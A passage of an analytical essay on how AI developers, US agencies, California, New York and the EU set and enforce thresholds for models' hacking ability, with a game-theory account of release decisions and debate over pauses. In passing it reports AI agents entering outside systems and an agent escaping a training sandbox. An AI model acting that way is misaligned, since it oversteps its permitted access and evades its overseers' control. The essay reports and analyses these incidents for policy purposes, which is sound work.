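But the public gets none of the results. If the NSA finds that Alder's model is a covered frontier model and Birch's isn't, neither company has to announce it. If Birch then releases its model publicly, a hospital can't tell whether the model scored below the threshold, passed the review with conditions or never went through it. Outsiders also can't see when the threshold changes. The order directs agencies to "maintain" the benchmark, which Cooley presumes means keeping up with the frontier, so a model covered in August might fall below the threshold in force by December.

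Errors would also be hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside validation. If the NSA gave models poor hacking tools, it would underestimate what all of them could do. It might still rank them roughly correctly but could miss that several had crossed the threshold.

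The Federation proposes that research centres with government contracts, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the benchmark. These centres have secure facilities and staff who already work with the agencies concerned. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal officials would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners. Assessment by these centres would make the threshold more reliable without making it public, but it would add time and cost.

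Some members of Congress want to go further. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presents the benchmark as groundwork for such a law, because a mandatory system would need a way to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

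The reported framework also leaves out open-weight models, so it can't be used to compare Astra with Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4. Axios adds that nothing in it restricts them after release. Companies that publish weights therefore face fewer obstacles, but some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter because the best public comparisons of models' hacking ability have come from the UK's AISI. AISI was still publishing results for OpenAI's models in December, so the framework hasn't ended this work. If it did, a secret comparison would replace AISI's public ones.

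### Public laws, private thresholds

California's Senate Bill 53 applies its strictest duties to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

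The law does set one definition of catastrophic risk for everyone. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. For hacking, the model must carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. This requirement is close to the top of Meta's and OpenAI's scales but far from Microsoft's, which concerns help to a human attacker. If a criminal used a model's exploit to shut down a hospital network, the attack might cause enormous harm without meeting this part of the definition.

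Even the shared definition doesn't specify how capable a model must be before its developer acts. As under the Seoul pledge, Alder and Birch could choose very different thresholds and both say they were guarding against the same billion-dollar attack. Both would comply if they followed their own documents. Companies may even benefit legally from vague wording, because one that promises "appropriate" safeguards has more room to argue that it kept its promise than one that promises to restrict any model scoring above 50 per cent on a named test.

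Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act doesn't set a cyber threshold. The act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to follow California's approach more closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The European Union comes closest to regulating the thresholds themselves. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice offers one way to show compliance. Every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must assess the risk of cyber offence. Signatories define tiers of risk based on what a model can do. These tiers must be "measurable", and they must include at least one that the model hasn't reached.

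These demands would improve some of the existing wordings. Google DeepMind, for example, would need something easier to measure than expected harm. Astra is already at the top of OpenAI's published scale, so the company would seem to need a still higher tier for Astra in the documents it keeps for European regulators. But developers could still set measurable tiers at different levels. Alder could restrict models that solve 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, while Birch restricts those that solve 90 per cent.

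| Rule | Who sets the cyber threshold | Can the public see it? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and framework | NSA director, with other officials | No | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Each developer | Yes, apart from permitted redactions | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Each developer | Yes, apart from permitted redactions | Binding from January 2027 |
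| EU Code of Practice | Each developer, in measurable terms | Often only in summary | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act behind it is binding |

The European and Californian laws each set a common numerical threshold for developers, but it is based on the computation used to train a model, not on how well the model can hack. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. These thresholds determine which companies have duties under each law.

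### Enforcement so far

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned a cyber threshold. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models that reached the High threshold. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for High models that could also work independently for long periods, and it didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex could.

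The allegation had no legal force by itself, since only the attorney general can enforce the law. But it shows how enforcement works when companies write their own thresholds. The dispute was over what OpenAI's sentence meant, not how dangerous the model was. Anthropic could have released an identical model without facing the same complaint, because its scaling policy had never promised those safeguards for hacking.

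California's later case concerns an actual attack, the break-in at Hugging Face. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A court could rule on that claim without deciding how capable a model must be to count as High or Critical.

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic similar questions about how they contain and test their models, after agents from both companies had entered outside systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers doubt that these powers apply here, because the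 AI Act has an exemption for research and the models were still being tested when the incidents occurred.

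## Does the pressure to release sooner change the thresholds?

Competition has led one developer, Anthropic, to change its promises, though not its cyber threshold. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep its models' risks acceptably low, and gave its rivals' likely behaviour as a main reason. There is weaker evidence that competition has shortened tests or loosened rules elsewhere, and companies have also held models back or slowed their work even though this put them at some disadvantage.

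### A game between two developers

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each built a model that can find and exploit zero-days, and each must decide whether to release it or hold it back. The table gives invented scores for how well each company does, with Alder's score first.

| | Birch holds back | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alder releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

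If Birch holds back, Alder gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If Birch releases, Alder gets 2 by releasing and 1 by holding back. Alder therefore does better by releasing, whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. Both release and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither company is reckless.

Now suppose that victims sue a company that releases alone, or customers stop trusting it, so its score falls from 4 to 2. Alder now does best by holding back if Birch holds back (3 instead of 2) and by releasing if Birch releases (2 instead of 1), so its decision depends on what it expects Birch to do. If Alder thinks the chance that Birch will hold back is *p*, holding back gives Alder an average of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Releasing gives it 2 either way, so holding back is better if *p* is above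 one half.

If a lone releaser faces a penalty of *L*, holding back is better for Alder when *p* × *L* is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance that Birch will hold back. With a penalty of 4, Alder needs only a little more than a one-in-four chance that Birch will hold back. With a penalty of 1 or less, Alder has no reason to hold back even if it is certain that Birch will. Heavier liability and better information about a rival can therefore partly substitute for each other.

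Comparable thresholds would provide some of that information. Suppose Birch announces that it has restricted its model. If that could mean anything from a partner-only release to a public one with filters, Alder may see only a 40 per cent chance that Birch's restriction matches its own. Holding back then gives Alder 1.8 on average, so it releases. If both companies used the same threshold and test, and an outsider had confirmed Birch's restriction, Alder might put the chance at 90 per cent, even if Birch had done the same thing in both cases. Holding back would then give Alder 2.8 on average.

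Real developers have more than one rival, which makes restraint harder. If a release by any one of seven rivals would spoil the arrangement, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all seven do so is 48 per cent. However, companies face the same choice again every few months with new models. Even without a penalty, Alder gains only 1 by releasing alone today and loses 1 in every later round if Birch stops cooperating. Holding back is worthwhile if Alder gives each round more than half the weight of the one before. But Birch can only respond if it can tell that Alder has broken the arrangement.

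Developers also have options between releasing a model and holding it back. OpenAI released a guarded version of GPT-6 Astra to the public and kept its most advanced hacking help for vetted users. Anthropic could reasonably see that as either holding back or releasing.

### What the frameworks say about rivals

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's model would keep its rating, so a Critical model would still be rated Critical but could have weaker safeguards.

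Suppose a third company, Cedar, releases a powerful model with filters that stop 30 per cent of harmful requests. Alder and Birch stop 95 per cent, and both have adopted OpenAI's clause. Both may then weaken their filters towards Cedar's level, as long as they stay above it, so the least careful company determines the lower limit for the others. The condition about overall risk should prevent a large fall, although each company judges for itself whether it has met it.

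Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group considers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the risk that other companies' models above the same threshold already pose. It can do so even if no rival has behaved badly and OpenAI hasn't met the conditions for lowering its safeguards. When Astra was released, however, OpenAI said it had "significantly strengthened" its protections against harmful cyber actions.

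Anthropic's current scaling policy has separate commitments for three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
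| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these commitments depends on hacking ability. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research, for example by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The promise about better safeguards covers only the risks that the policy prioritises, which don't include cyberattacks. If OpenAI built a much better classifier for exploit requests, the policy wouldn't require Anthropic to match it.

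Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models already pose. If it uses this argument to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These requirements make marginal risk more visible than OpenAI's rules do, but again they apply only to the risks in the scaling policy.

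Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks also allowed their restrictions to depend on what other developers did. In the February version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its critical risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. A model might therefore stop being critical once a rival released one that could enable the same scenario.

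For cyber risk, baselines may matter more than any of these clauses. Amazon counts only the help a model gives beyond what other public tools provide, and Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 are meant to treat a search for flaws as less risky if other widely available models could find them. A rival's release can therefore loosen both rules without anyone deciding on or announcing a change.

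### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how the exception to this commitment grew. In 2023, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

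The third version, of 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic described a collective action problem, much like the game above. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

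Anthropic cited competition as one cause of the change, but it also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It said that its inconclusive tests had weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to build. For example, it cited a RAND report's finding that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

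The rewrite reversed what Anthropic does when it is unsure about its rivals. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, the company started from a high level of protection and could reduce it if competitors didn't do the same. Now it starts from a lower level and promises more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. In the game, Alder holds back under the old policy unless it sees Birch release. Under the new policy, it releases unless it sees Birch hold back. If neither company can interpret the other's restrictions, the old policy therefore leads them to hold back and the new one leads them to release.

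Williams and Freund were first concerned that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also argued that a real pause would have been a credible warning, and that a published report admitting high risk wouldn't get the same reaction. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to see the change more favourably. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They thought it better to admit the constraint and publish more about the risks. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards.

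Zvi Mowshowitz was much less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objecting that the policy had "no pre-deployment gate mechanism", so nothing in it would stop an unsafe release. Anthropic promises a strong argument for safety in some cases, but Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz added that the list of commitments omits what he considers the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with weaker safeguards. He presumed that Anthropic would then go ahead as long as it considered itself sufficiently safer than that competitor.

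Anthropic's later revisions address part of this. In April, the company clarified that it might pause even where none of its competitor commitments applied, and it says in the current text that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Mowshowitz welcomed the board and the trust's power to block some decisions, but wanted it to cover every substantial increase in capability.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, six weeks after the rewrite, supports both sides. It showed that Anthropic could give up sales without a rule requiring it to. But competitors could not have predicted the decision from the policy, so they could not have relied on it when deciding whether to hold back their own models. Unpredictable restraint of this kind does little to make Alder expect Birch to hold back.

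The effect on cyber thresholds was small, because the old policy hadn't required any particular restriction for hacking. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had removed a category that both OpenAI and Google treat as a core test. Williams and Freund suggested an explanation unrelated to competition, that Anthropic may have come to think hacking was unlikely to cause the kind of catastrophe the policy covers.

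### Evidence that pressure loosens the rules

A company under pressure can release a model sooner without changing the threshold by testing less thoroughly, concluding that the model is still below the threshold, or accepting weaker safeguards. According to Williams and Freund's account of Anthropic's reasoning, the company's old policy created an incentive to conclude that a model was still below the threshold, because declaring that it had reached a higher level would have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

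In 2025, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". In the framework it published that April, OpenAI said it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Faster releases had therefore influenced how OpenAI measured its models, but a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one. If hacking tasks that used to take staff a month can be run by software in two days, the company has saved time without losing evidence. It loses evidence if it also drops the slow work that software can't do, such as the long expert-run tests that later contributed to Astra's Critical rating.

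On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, and it began applying that level of safeguards to its models the same month. It reasoned that the dangers were more likely to come from a jailbreak that many people could use than from an employee stealing the model. That may well be right. But a company working through the details of a standard will find both real mistakes and requirements that would delay a launch, so the date alone doesn't establish which reason mattered more. In April 2026, Google DeepMind did the opposite and extended its security standard for misuse to cover insiders.

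Companies can also set thresholds so high that they rarely apply. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the 2025 text called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one apparently "extremely high". The High threshold mentions automating hackers' work, but the critic pointed out that a model might help human hackers enormously before it could do that. OpenAI has since chosen the stricter rating for both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, which doesn't suggest that it used the wording to avoid its own rules.

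The same critic thought cyber misuse was a fairly low-stakes problem for models that stay on the developer's servers, because the company would probably notice small-scale misuse and could withdraw the model. This makes an early release less dangerous than the game implies. Anthropic did switch off Fable 5 within hours in June, but withdrawing a model doesn't delete the exploits it has already written.

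Some of the most direct evidence of pressure to release sooner comes from staff. For example, OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal safety warnings. They may have done so out of haste or because they thought the warnings were wrong. In September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked the company's more cautious tone to resignations and public warnings by former researchers. The resignations probably worked against the pressure to release, since they made appearing careless more damaging to the company's reputation.

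### What release dates can show

Rival releases have often come close together, which could suggest a race. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and released GPT-5.5 about nine days later. In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic announced Fable 5.2.

But companies that release models often will sometimes release them close together by chance. Suppose Birch releases a model every six weeks and ignores Alder. The chance that Birch will release something in the ten days after any particular Alder release is about 24 per cent, and the chance that this will happen at least once in four Alder releases is roughly two in three. OpenAI had also started its trusted access programme in February, two months before Mythos Preview, so it already had a system for offering GPT-5.4-Cyber. A launch date that moved forward after a rival's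 announcement, or a test that ended early because of one, would be much better evidence of pressure than the dates alone.

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on the day it published its rewritten policy, which dropped the promise to pause. It then withheld the model because of its hacking ability, though neither version of the policy required that. Withholding it suggests that Anthropic did not drop the promise because of the model, despite the timing.

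Fable 5 is a harder case, because Anthropic released it only a week after writing that adequate safeguards didn't exist yet. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to hurry, but it had also put more staff on the safeguards. Competition may have sped up both the release and the safeguards, since a company that believes it can't sell a model until the filters are ready has a commercial reason to finish them. Anthropic says its older policy sped up work on its classifiers for biological weapons by requiring safeguards before new models could launch.

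### Restraint and what it cost

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026, in *Time*) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety. A day later, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic, a major rival, saw no need to pause. In the game, OpenAI's choice scores worst when the other player doesn't follow.

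OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while it carried out smaller ones. But it released Astra to the public less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical. By 11 September, according to Siddiqui, people were using Astra so much that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity. Since OpenAI had more demand than it could serve, the short delay probably didn't lose it many customers.

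The pause is therefore weak evidence about the situation that worried Anthropic, in which a careful developer stops for so long that it falls behind. It does suggest that a developer can stop some of its work for a few weeks without falling behind.

OpenAI paused again in September. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's statement that it stopped training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox. OpenAI was arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals when it made the statement, so it had a reason to emphasise the cost.

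Accidents played a large part in both pauses. In August, OpenAI cited both the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra's abilities, so the Critical threshold was only part of the reason. An accident raises the penalty for carelessness, because a second break-in soon after the first would do far more damage to a company in court and in public. That effect may fade after a period without accidents, whereas a threshold is supposed to work before anything has gone wrong.

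Competition may also spread good practices. Anthropic hoped its first scaling policy would start a "race to the top", and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. In 2026, all three companies also introduced programmes for vetted defenders, with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber in February, Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April and Google's Fairwind by October. Here too, the companies may have acted independently, since all three faced the problem that defenders and attackers want the same help. But once one company offers defenders a less restricted model, its rivals have a commercial reason to do the same, and vetting customers is a safer way to compete than removing the safeguards for everyone.

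### Proposals to slow down together

OpenAI has increasingly argued that developers should slow down together. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui noted that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI has since written that technical work inside individual companies "will not be enough" and that shared standards should cover when to slow or stop development. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and expresses doubt that all frontier developers will agree on one.

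On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had made a more specific suggestion, to base limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score means better prediction. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one.

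Every company could calculate perplexity on the same text, which gives it an advantage over words such as "hardened" and "meaningful", but it would make a poor cyber threshold because it measures general ability. A developer could train a model further on hacking tasks and make it much better at writing exploits without much change in how well it predicts ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore pose very different risks to a hospital's network.

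Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. Alder can't be more confident that Birch is holding back if nobody checks, and it loses nothing extra by releasing alone if there is no penalty. The proposal would need checks or penalties, and probably both, to change what a company in the game does.

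OpenAI also doesn't want to end competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the text of OpenAI's November proposal, Altman and Brockman say competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If every developer accepted the same limit, they could still compete below it on price, reliability or how well their models help defenders.

### Does holding back buy only months?

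A developer can argue that holding a model back achieves little if a rival will soon release a similar one. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

The leading rivals were faster. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and released it three months after the forecast. Astra did better than Mythos Preview at long attacks. Google gave the first defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon, which is about as good as Astra at writing exploits, in October.

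Two companies aren't "many", though, and both released their models with safeguards. The more dangerous part of the forecast was that somebody would release such a model without safeguards, and an open-weight model would come closest to that. The best open-weight model that government testers had tried by July hadn't matched Mythos Preview, but one could catch up around the end of the year. The forecast was too slow for OpenAI and Google, and it is too early to judge it for the rest of the industry.

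Anthropic chose to end its own restriction sooner than any of this required, releasing Fable 5 after only nine weeks.

How much a longer delay helps depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws during it. Suppose a model finds 10,000 serious flaws and software makers can fix 400 a week. A nine-week delay lets them fix 3,600 before attackers get a similar model, while a six-month delay lets them fix all 10,000. If they doubled their speed, they could fix 7,200 in nine weeks. Anthropic believes that checking, reporting and patching flaws has become the bottleneck, and it plans to shift its help for defenders from finding flaws to fixing them.

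A small group of partners can't repair everything. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Each month of tight restriction keeps the model from most of these defenders as well as from attackers, so a longer delay isn't always better. The next model will also find flaws that this one missed, and defenders will need another head start.

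Even so, in cybersecurity, a delay's short length is a weak reason to reject it. Once users install a fix, the flaw is gone from their systems, however many models can later find it. And if rivals catch up within a few months, the developer that waits loses only a few months of sales from being first.
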